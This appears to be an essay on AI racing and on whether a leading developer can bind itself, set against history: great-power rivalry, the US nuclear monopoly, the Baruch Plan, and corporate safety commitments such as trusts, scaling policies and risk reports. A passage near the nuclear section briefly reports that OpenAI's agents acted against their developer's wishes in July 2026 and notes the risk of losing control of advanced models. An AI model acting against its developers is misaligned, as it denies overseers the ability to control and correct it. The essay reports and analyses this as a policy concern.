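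Defensive realists reply that a state which seeks too much power provokes the coalition it fears. Germany looks like their best example, but Mearsheimer can answer that its neighbours feared its size and industry, regardless of its navy. The Franco-Russian alliance of 1894 supports him, because it predates Germany's naval build-up. Germany also came close to winning the First World War against several great powers at once, which suggests its bid for power was more a bad gamble than a delusion. A state can want hegemony and still choose its wars carefully, so Mearsheimer could oppose the 2003 invasion of Iraq without contradicting his theory. He was one of 32 scholars who paid for a newspaper advertisement against it.

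Britain's naval race with Germany supports the case for superiority. Britain outspent Germany two to one, kept its lead and used it to blockade Germany during the war. No coalition formed against Britain, although its navy was the largest in the world. One reason is that a navy with a small army behind it could not conquer France or Russia. Britain also made concessions in colonial disputes while it was building ships. Its experience suggests that a leader should also reassure everyone except its main rival.

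### When does assertiveness fail?

Mearsheimer cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, of which the state that started the war won 39. Someone who studied only the other 24 would conclude that assertiveness always fails. But the count doesn't show whether winning made those states safer, and the invasion of Iraq would have counted as a victory in April 2003.

Rudloff (2013) tested both kinds of realism on the major powers from 1820 to 2000 and found little support for either over the whole period. Defensive realism did better when the years before the First World War and after the Second were studied separately. Snyder's book also reduces the selection problem by comparing Germany and Japan with Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, which overreached too but were better at pulling back.

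It helps to set the two failures beside some successes:

| Case | Aim | How others reacted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1864–71 | Unite Germany | Most great powers stayed out | Success |
| Germany, 1898–1914 | Force concessions from Britain | Britain moved closer to France and Russia | Less secure |
| Britain, 1906–14 | Keep its naval lead | France and Russia settled disputes with it | Kept the lead |
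| United States, 1991 | Drive Iraq out of Kuwait | Many states joined or helped to pay | Success |
| United States, 2003 | Replace Iraq's government | Allies split and Iraqis rebelled | Long, costly occupation |

In the successful cases, the state had an aim it could achieve and then stop, and other powers could accept the result. It also helped if the opponent seemed to be the aggressor. Bismarck manoeuvred France into declaring war in 1870, and in 1991 Iraq had already invaded Kuwait. Tirpitz's fleet and the 2003 invasion of Iraq both relied on others giving way, and the planners had no good answer when those others resisted. Germany's rival could afford to spend more, and the people who resisted in Iraq had more at stake than the occupiers.

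These conditions are plausible, but five cases are too few to establish them, and the cases also differ in many other ways. Mearsheimer could fairly argue that Prussia's success shows how much a state can gain by force.

### How writers on AI use this history

Some critics of Aschenbrenner and Amodei use the German case to argue against a bid for American dominance in AI. They draw on power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising state challenges a dominant one, as Germany challenged Britain and France before 1914. They fear that China will push back harder the more the United States tries to dominate.

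The theory does not fully support the critics. If the danger comes from a challenger catching up, a supporter of export controls could use the same case to argue for keeping China far behind. Balance-of-threat theory supports the critics better, because it says that the threat depends on how the leader behaves as well as on the size of its lead.

These critics use Afghanistan more than Iraq to show the limits of military superiority. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority there and spent about $2.3 trillion on the war, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. They conclude that the outcome of most wars depends on how much a country is willing to spend and suffer, so better AI would not guarantee victory. They accept that superintelligence might change this, perhaps by allowing a country to win with so little spending and suffering that political will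 would matter much less.

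## What did the United States gain from its nuclear monopoly?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949. No AI developer can now expect a lead that long, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone how powerful the weapon was. These years are therefore a good test of whether a temporary lead in a dangerous technology can bring lasting security.

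### A race against a bomb that Germany was not building

The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. Two German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis worried about what Hitler might do with it. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Franklin Roosevelt to start an American programme. It became the Manhattan Project, which in its most expensive year took 0.4% of the country's economic output.

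Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons. German officials and physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

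The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. American investigators found papers showing this in Strasbourg in November 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had heard much the same from a British colleague that autumn, and he left the project. No other scientist resigned for that reason. According to Belfield, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him from telling his colleagues why he was leaving.

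Rotblat later described why the others stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. By then the project also had a huge organisation behind it and was less than a year from success.

The scientists are hard to blame for starting, since they could not rule out a German bomb and a Nazi monopoly would have been a catastrophe. Belfield agrees, but he is more critical of what happened later, when better information changed almost nothing. He also thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. This is a guess, since Britain had started a serious bomb programme before the United States did and might well have returned to it after the war.

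### Missiles that the Soviet Union did not have

American experts overestimated a rival again in the missile race of the late 1950s. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, an official panel warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. The 1961 count, mentioned earlier, was four.

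Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, realised that the new count also cast doubt on his belief that the Soviet Union was planning world conquest. It could have built hundreds of missiles during the only years when they would have given it a decisive advantage, and it had chosen not to.

The Army and Navy had doubted the Air Force's figures, but their objections had little influence. Secrecy also helped the mistake persist, because the government classified the correct estimate above top secret. The United States kept building missiles after 1961 anyway. Belfield describes a similar "bomber gap" from the mid-1950s. American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union made only 93 of the model that had caused the alarm.

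These cases do not show that states usually overestimate their rivals. When a reader of the essay objected that Belfield had focused on examples that fit his warning, he replied that he meant to tell a cautionary tale, not establish a pattern. In his version for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), he wrote that not every sprint for a new weapon is a mistake. American officials made the opposite error with the Soviet atomic bomb, underestimating how soon it would come.

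### A monopoly with few bombs

The American stockpile was tiny at first. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher ones, but both show that the United States had few bombs until 1948:

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
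|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Even these numbers overstate the force. In early 1947 the United States probably had the parts for seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. Few people knew this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the atomic energy law, complained in 1949 that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs or 500 (Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010)).

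### Why the United States did not attack first

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept international control of atomic energy or have its atomic plants bombed. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, despite his reputation as a pacifist, also wanted the United States to threaten war.

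*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why the United States never launched a preventive attack on the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was un-American. The attack might also have failed, because the United States had few bombs and too little intelligence about Soviet atomic facilities to know where to aim them. Planners expected the Red Army to respond by occupying Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.

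Some officials also saw no reason to hurry because they expected the monopoly to last well into the 1950s. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, public support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

### What the bomb did in diplomacy

James Byrnes, President Truman's secretary of state, at first expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. By the end of 1945 he had found that it did not help, and he turned to proposals for sharing control of atomic energy. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. When it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain. They were the same type that had attacked Hiroshima, but they had not been adapted to carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade.

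The bomb may have been better at preventing Soviet moves than at reversing them. Western armies in Europe were weak after the war, and the Red Army never attacked them. But it might not have attacked even without the bomb, since the American military generally believed in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war.

The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but more reassuring forecasts prevailed. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union's industry was too crude and its uranium too poor for it to catch up soon. In 1948 he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to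 an automobile.

Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union a great deal, and so did an official American account of the project, which Groves had supported publishing. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 translated copies of the account.

American officials overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb and the size of the Soviet missile force, but underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Either error can favour racing, because stopping seemed reckless when officials feared a rival and an agreement seemed unnecessary when they felt safely ahead.

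### The Baruch Plan

Some officials did want to give up the monopoly. In March 1946 a State Department committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written largely by a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspectors alone could not stop a state from turning a civilian atomic programme into a military one. The report proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan depended more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

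Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch made it tougher by insisting on swift punishment of violators, possibly by atomic attack, and he wanted no state to be able to veto that punishment in the Security Council. He also left uranium mining to private industry. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams (2005)). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan of his own.

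| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using bombs |
| American bombs | Go last | Go within three months |
| Main control | An international agency runs dangerous work and inspects the rest | Two committees under the Security Council |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each state's own laws, with the UN veto kept |
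| If the other side quits early | The Soviet Union has given away its secrets | The United States has given away its bombs |

### Why the plan failed

The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, also objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and that Baruch wanted both disclosed before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn partway through after giving up very little.

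The objection was fair, but under Gromyko's order of steps, the United States would have taken at least as great a risk. It would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Equal steps were hard to design because the two sides had different things to give up, and although a state can rebuild a bomb, it cannot take back a secret it has revealed.

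To reassure Washington, inspectors would have had to see every important Soviet mine and factory, which would have given the United States the list of targets its bombers lacked. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about this while American generals were talking of preventive war.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the order of steps was only one of several reasons the plan failed, any of which might have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In Washington, many officials supported international control only if it required no sacrifice from the United States. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

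Baruch argued most loudly with the Soviet delegation over the veto, which hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council said. In December the commission voted ten to none for his plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it, though they know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They think agreement would have needed very different conditions, such as Soviet willingness to accept a junior role or roughly equal forces on both sides.

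### From the hydrogen bomb to arms control

The Soviet test led the United States to consider the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build one. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested that countries pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors because other countries would probably detect a test. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

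The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union had a fully developed one three years later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. If he was right, a pledge of restraint would have failed, as the Baruch Plan did. But the pledge, which nobody tried, would have required much less of both sides than the plan did.

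The explosive power of the American stockpile rose more than 2,000-fold between 1950 and 1960, by the Department of Energy's figures. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Britain, France and China had tested nuclear bombs by then.

Governments adopted nuclear limits in stages. An international agency began inspecting civilian nuclear programmes after 1957, a treaty in 1963 banned tests above ground, and another in 1968 aimed to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In 1972, when their forces were roughly equal, the United States and the Soviet Union finally limited some of their own missiles. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan* soon afterwards, hoping that the failure of 1946 would help negotiators prepare for the next round of talks.

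### Was the United States safer?

The United States gained four years as the only nuclear power and used them mostly to make more bombs. In 1945 no country could destroy an American city, but twenty years later the Soviet Union could destroy most of them. The monopoly did not prevent this, though it did not cause all of it, because Stalin would almost certainly have built a bomb anyway.

People who value superiority can reply that those four years mattered. Western Europe recovered under American protection, and the NATO alliance formed in April 1949, before the Soviet test. Stalin agreed to North Korea's invasion of the South only in early 1950, after it. But he had other reasons to grow bolder, including the communist victory in China. Later in 1950, China sent its army against American troops in Korea, although the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and China had none.

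Two political science studies from 2013 addressed the question more generally. Matthew Kroenig studied crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats meant to force another state to give something up, and found that threats from nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states with and without the bomb, so the two findings partly concern different questions. They also accept that nuclear weapons can deter an attack, even if the weapons are of little use for extracting concessions.

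The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports both sides. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, removed his missiles from Cuba while the United States had far more warheads. But the American lead may also have helped cause the crisis, since one of his reasons for sending the missiles was to make up for Soviet inferiority, which the United States had publicly announced a year earlier. President Kennedy also secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey, and he later put the odds that the crisis would have ended in war at between one in three and even.

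### What people in the AI debate take from this history

Critics of racing use the case as a warning. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of *The Manhattan Trap*, points out that the arms race that followed the monopoly brought the United States closer to destruction than before. Belfield feared that AI researchers would one day convince themselves that there was an "AGI gap" and support a sprint costing about $84 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project took.

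Spending on AI now far exceeds that figure, and American companies are clearly racing each other. It is less certain that China's government is making an all-out effort to reach superintelligence first. The case for an American sprint depends on whether it is, so Belfield's advice to find out before sprinting still applies.

Supporters of an American lead draw other lessons. Aschenbrenner's essays, discussed earlier, praise Szilard for persuading colleagues to keep a key measurement secret, which may have helped to steer German physicists toward a slower method. He wants AI laboratories to guard their findings in the same way. Supporters can also argue that it mattered who had the bomb first, since Truman did not use his monopoly to conquer anyone and few people would have trusted Stalin with one. This is the best argument the case offers for a democratic lead, although Truman held back partly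 because he was short of bombs and targets. A government with a powerful AI model might not face the same shortage, because it could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) uses the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to argue for détente, a deliberate easing of tension between rivals. He compares those years to the months when only American companies had models of the Mythos class. He thinks China has more to fear now than the Soviet Union did then, because American leaders show less restraint than Truman did. China might therefore act first, in his view, perhaps by taking control of trade with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Ferguson wants the American and Chinese governments to negotiate AI arms control before that happens.

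His history does not fully support his expectation that China will need talks now because it is behind. He says the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its forces until it had caught up, and Stalin, who was behind in 1946, went on to build a bomb. Anthropic's claim that China will cooperate more readily if the American lead grows has the same weakness. China might still behave differently if it found advanced chips harder to make than the Soviet Union found bombs. A weaker power will also sometimes accept a limited agreement, as the Soviet Union did with the 1963 test ban, when the United States had several times as many warheads.

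Other writers focus on the Baruch Plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to states' unwillingness to give up sovereignty and calls for new agreements that make it easier for them to do so. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more achievable than a single international monopoly. The later treaties support that view, though they came after the arms race had grown very dangerous.

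### Where the comparison breaks down

Truman could offer to hand over the American bomb programme because his government owned it. Private companies own the frontier models, and customers already depend on them, so giving them up would be a much greater loss than closing a few military plants would have been in 1946. A president could still restrict the companies by law, but they would have money and customers to help them resist.

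AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. Despite its excellent spies, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model as soon as they have enough chips to run it. Even without theft, a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. In that skill at least, the "monopoly" that Ferguson described in June was almost over by October.

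Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference that makes an AI race harder to stabilise. Once a state can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. This helped the United States and the Soviet Union accept limits in the 1970s. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so two equal rivals might have no reason to stop.

The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that an AI model can act against its developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, while a bomb does nothing until people use it. Being first to build a powerful model may therefore not make the winner safe. This could make agreement easier than it was in 1946, because each side has a reason to slow down even if it does not trust the other. But both sides would have to believe in the danger, and the evidence for it is less vivid than the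 ruins of Hiroshima.

Nuclear scientists did face one danger that would have killed both the winners and the losers of the race. Manhattan Project physicists, like Heisenberg, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before the first test, they calculated how much energy such a fire would gain and lose, and concluded that it could not sustain itself. AI developers have no equivalent way to calculate whether a more capable model will stay under control.

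## Can a leading developer bind itself?

The Baruch Plan failed partly because each government feared that it would give up its bombs or its secrets and the other would then back out. A leading AI developer faces similar doubts when it promises to be careful, because its rivals, its government and the public know that keeping the promise may one day become expensive and that the company will then want to abandon it.

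### Why a winner might tie its own hands

The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied this problem among states in *After Victory* (2001). A state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that the others accept. Ikenberry argues that a far-sighted winner has good reason to build such an order. Its advantage will fade, and forcing others to obey takes a lot of resources in the meantime. Rules that limit it now may still protect its interests when it is weaker. Weaker states agree because they fear that the winner will otherwise dominate or abandon them.

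This theory of strategic restraint depends on the winner's promises being believable. Ikenberry thinks democracy helps, because foreign governments can follow the debate, lobby the people who decide, and anticipate changes in policy. Institutions also help, by creating routines and dependencies that make them hard to leave. After the United States joined NATO in 1949, it put troops in Europe under a joint command, which gave its allies some say in how it used them.

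Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. After Napoleon's defeat, Britain returned many of the colonies it had captured and agreed to regular meetings with Austria, Prussia and Russia. The four powers made few firm commitments, since British ministers could not bind Parliament and policy in each of the other three states depended on a single ruler. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed a League of Nations whose members would protect each other from attack, but the US Senate rejected the treaty and the United States, the strongest state, never joined. After 1945 the United States went much further, through the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO. Ikenberry attributes this to its lead, which was larger than earlier winners' had been, and to the fact that most of its main partners were democracies.

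The failure of 1919 is awkward for Ikenberry's argument, because the open political system that should have made Wilson's promise believable stopped Wilson from making it. Fear of the Soviet Union could also explain much of what happened after 1945. Ikenberry's best answer to this second objection is that NATO outlived the Soviet Union.

Realists such as Mearsheimer reply that institutions mostly reflect what their strongest members want, and that those members leave or ignore them when it suits them. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a central promise of the postwar monetary system, without consulting his allies. In 2002 the United States withdrew from a treaty that limited missile defences, and a year later it invaded Iraq without the second UN resolution it had sought. But it stayed in NATO and the International Monetary Fund throughout,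 and bypassing the Security Council lost it support. Institutions seem to make breaking a promise more damaging to the member that breaks it, without making it impossible.

### Three questions to ask of a promise

Suppose a company would gain 10 by breaking a promise, and outsiders who notice can impose a loss of 40. If they have a 20% chance of noticing, the expected loss is 8, so the company still gains by breaking the promise. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 20, which is more than the gain. But if the company can openly rewrite the promise and lose only 3 to bad publicity, it will do that in either case.

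A promise is therefore only as strong as the cheapest way out of it. To judge one, we need to know whether outsiders can see a breach, who can enforce the limit, and what it would cost the company to change it. (A company may also keep a promise because its leaders believe in it, but outsiders can't observe that, and leaders change.)

A company can bind itself more firmly than a great power can, because a court can make it keep a contract, while no court can make the United States keep a treaty. Developers have made little use of this, and most of their promises give outsiders no right to sue.

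| Device | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who can enforce it? | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust, which chooses most of the board | They see appointments but not discussions | The trustees | Probably high |
| OpenAI's foundation, which chooses the company's board | They see appointments but not discussions | The foundation and two states' attorneys general | High |
| OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safer rival | Hardly, since OpenAI judges when it applies | Nobody | Low |
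| Windfall Clause, a proposed contract to share extreme profits | Yes, from audited accounts | Courts | High once signed |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Partly, from its reports | Mostly Anthropic itself | Low |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Hardly | Nobody | Low |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Only if an evaluator checks | Nobody | Low |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they may publish complaints | They can report but not stop anything | Bad publicity |

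### Anthropic's trust after the stock listing

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and are meant to know about fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. In May 2025 they appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, so they would have to choose directors willing to do so.

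When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it kept the trust and also gave its seven co-founders, through a body called Founder LLC, 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders own some of those shares too, so their real majority is larger.

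This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might object to an expensive safety decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests. The arrangement does less to protect anyone from the founders. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules excuse Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The two members of the board's safety committee, the head of the drug maker Novartis and a former Trump official, are both from outside the company.

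The listing also made it easier to sue Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that balance. In an unlisted company they must own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's valuation in May would have been worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A few worried investors could now bring a case, though courts usually give directors a lot of discretion. Other investors could also sue if they thought Anthropic was being too careful.

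There is no public case of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust removing a director or overruling Dario Amodei, the chief executive. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Even a board with full legal authority may be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days after most employees threatened to leave.

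### The OpenAI board that lost

OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity's board controlled the company it later set up. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but if they had kept him out, most of the staff could have moved to Microsoft.

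OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. A committee of the foundation's board can order the company to hold back a model on safety grounds. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the reorganisation after OpenAI accepted conditions. One condition requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety questions.

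OpenAI's arrangement is formally stronger than Anthropic's trust, because the foundation appoints the company's whole board and two states can hold OpenAI to its commitments. But when OpenAI reorganised, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so in overruling that board they would mostly have been overruling themselves. The states have been more active in public than the foundation. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that put growth and speed before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

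### Promises to help a rival or share the winnings

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It was worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

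OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with and start assisting a rival that shares its values and is close to building AGI would remove a competitor when racing was most dangerous. But OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions, and its leaders have strong reasons to conclude that none does. OpenAI may have come closest to acting on the pledge just after Altman's dismissal, when its board reportedly asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei about merging the two companies, but he declined.

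On 30 November 2026 OpenAI made a vaguer commitment. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and it asked every other frontier developer to promise the same. As Tech Trenches points out, OpenAI named no threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

Outsiders can check a promise about money more easily. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers sign a contract now to give away part of any extreme profits later. In its example, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $3.6 trillion would owe about $491 billion.

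A developer gives up little by signing an agreement to share profits while nobody knows who will win, and sharing them might also make the race safer. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula for a known lead, a leader that is 0.2 ahead would raise its safety level from 0.25 to 0.4 if a share of the profits reduced its rival's enmity from 0.8 to 0.5. A share would reduce enmity less if the rival feared domination.

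The contract would be hardest to enforce against the kind of company it was written for. A company that earned 3% of the world's income could hide its profits, take its gains as political power, or defy the court. No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI had a similar limit, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but dropped it when it reorganised in 2025.

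### How Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards allowed for, it would pause training until the safeguards were ready. It also promised to define the fourth level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at ASL-3.

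In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had not published the detailed warning tests for ASL-4 that it had promised to have by then. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had changed the promise before it fell due. Its main list of revisions omitted the change, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page included it.

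Other revisions made the policy more specific. In March 2025 Anthropic said it would add security if a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons, or could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic would now delay development if it had a significant lead and thought that the risk of catastrophe was serious. It promised regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals instead. Besides its competitors' behaviour, the company gave three reasons for the change: tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly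 provide the strongest safeguards alone.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the new condition may never apply. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, liked the new emphasis on reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Anthropic is right that a promise it could not keep would have misled people. But it had presented the promise as a limit on itself, and it removed that limit as models were nearing the point where it would matter.

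A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can still easily drop a limit it no longer likes, because the law lets it rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

### What the Risk Reports reveal

The first report under the new version was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. The reports have contained some embarrassing admissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic itself disclosed this gap in its safeguards. Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, asked it to look for omissions in a draft, and published its criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record". A company's own model is a poor substitute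 for an independent reviewer, but a company that only wanted good publicity would not have published that criticism.

METR found a more serious omission. It concluded that Anthropic's public report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and thought that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

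This bears on Anthropic's scaling policy, which treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research as a danger threshold. The company has described that as roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. It is still unclear whether it has, because the comparison periods differ and METR's range is wide. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Anthropic will therefore be assessing itself, although METR has made the question much harder to ignore.

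### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was limiting itself. It had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It adopted a 14-day waiting period before using any model that advances the frontier to improve later ones. Safety and security research is exempt. It also moved staff to safety work.

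These steps went further than version 3.0 required, since Anthropic had no clear lead over OpenAI in November. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it later delayed a training run anyway, so a weak promise does not always mean reckless behaviour. But rivals can't rely on this restraint, because Anthropic may end it whenever it likes.

The steps also slow dangerous capabilities by less than their length suggests. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model for two milestones, an AI that can fully automate AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

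| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks to automated AI research and 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

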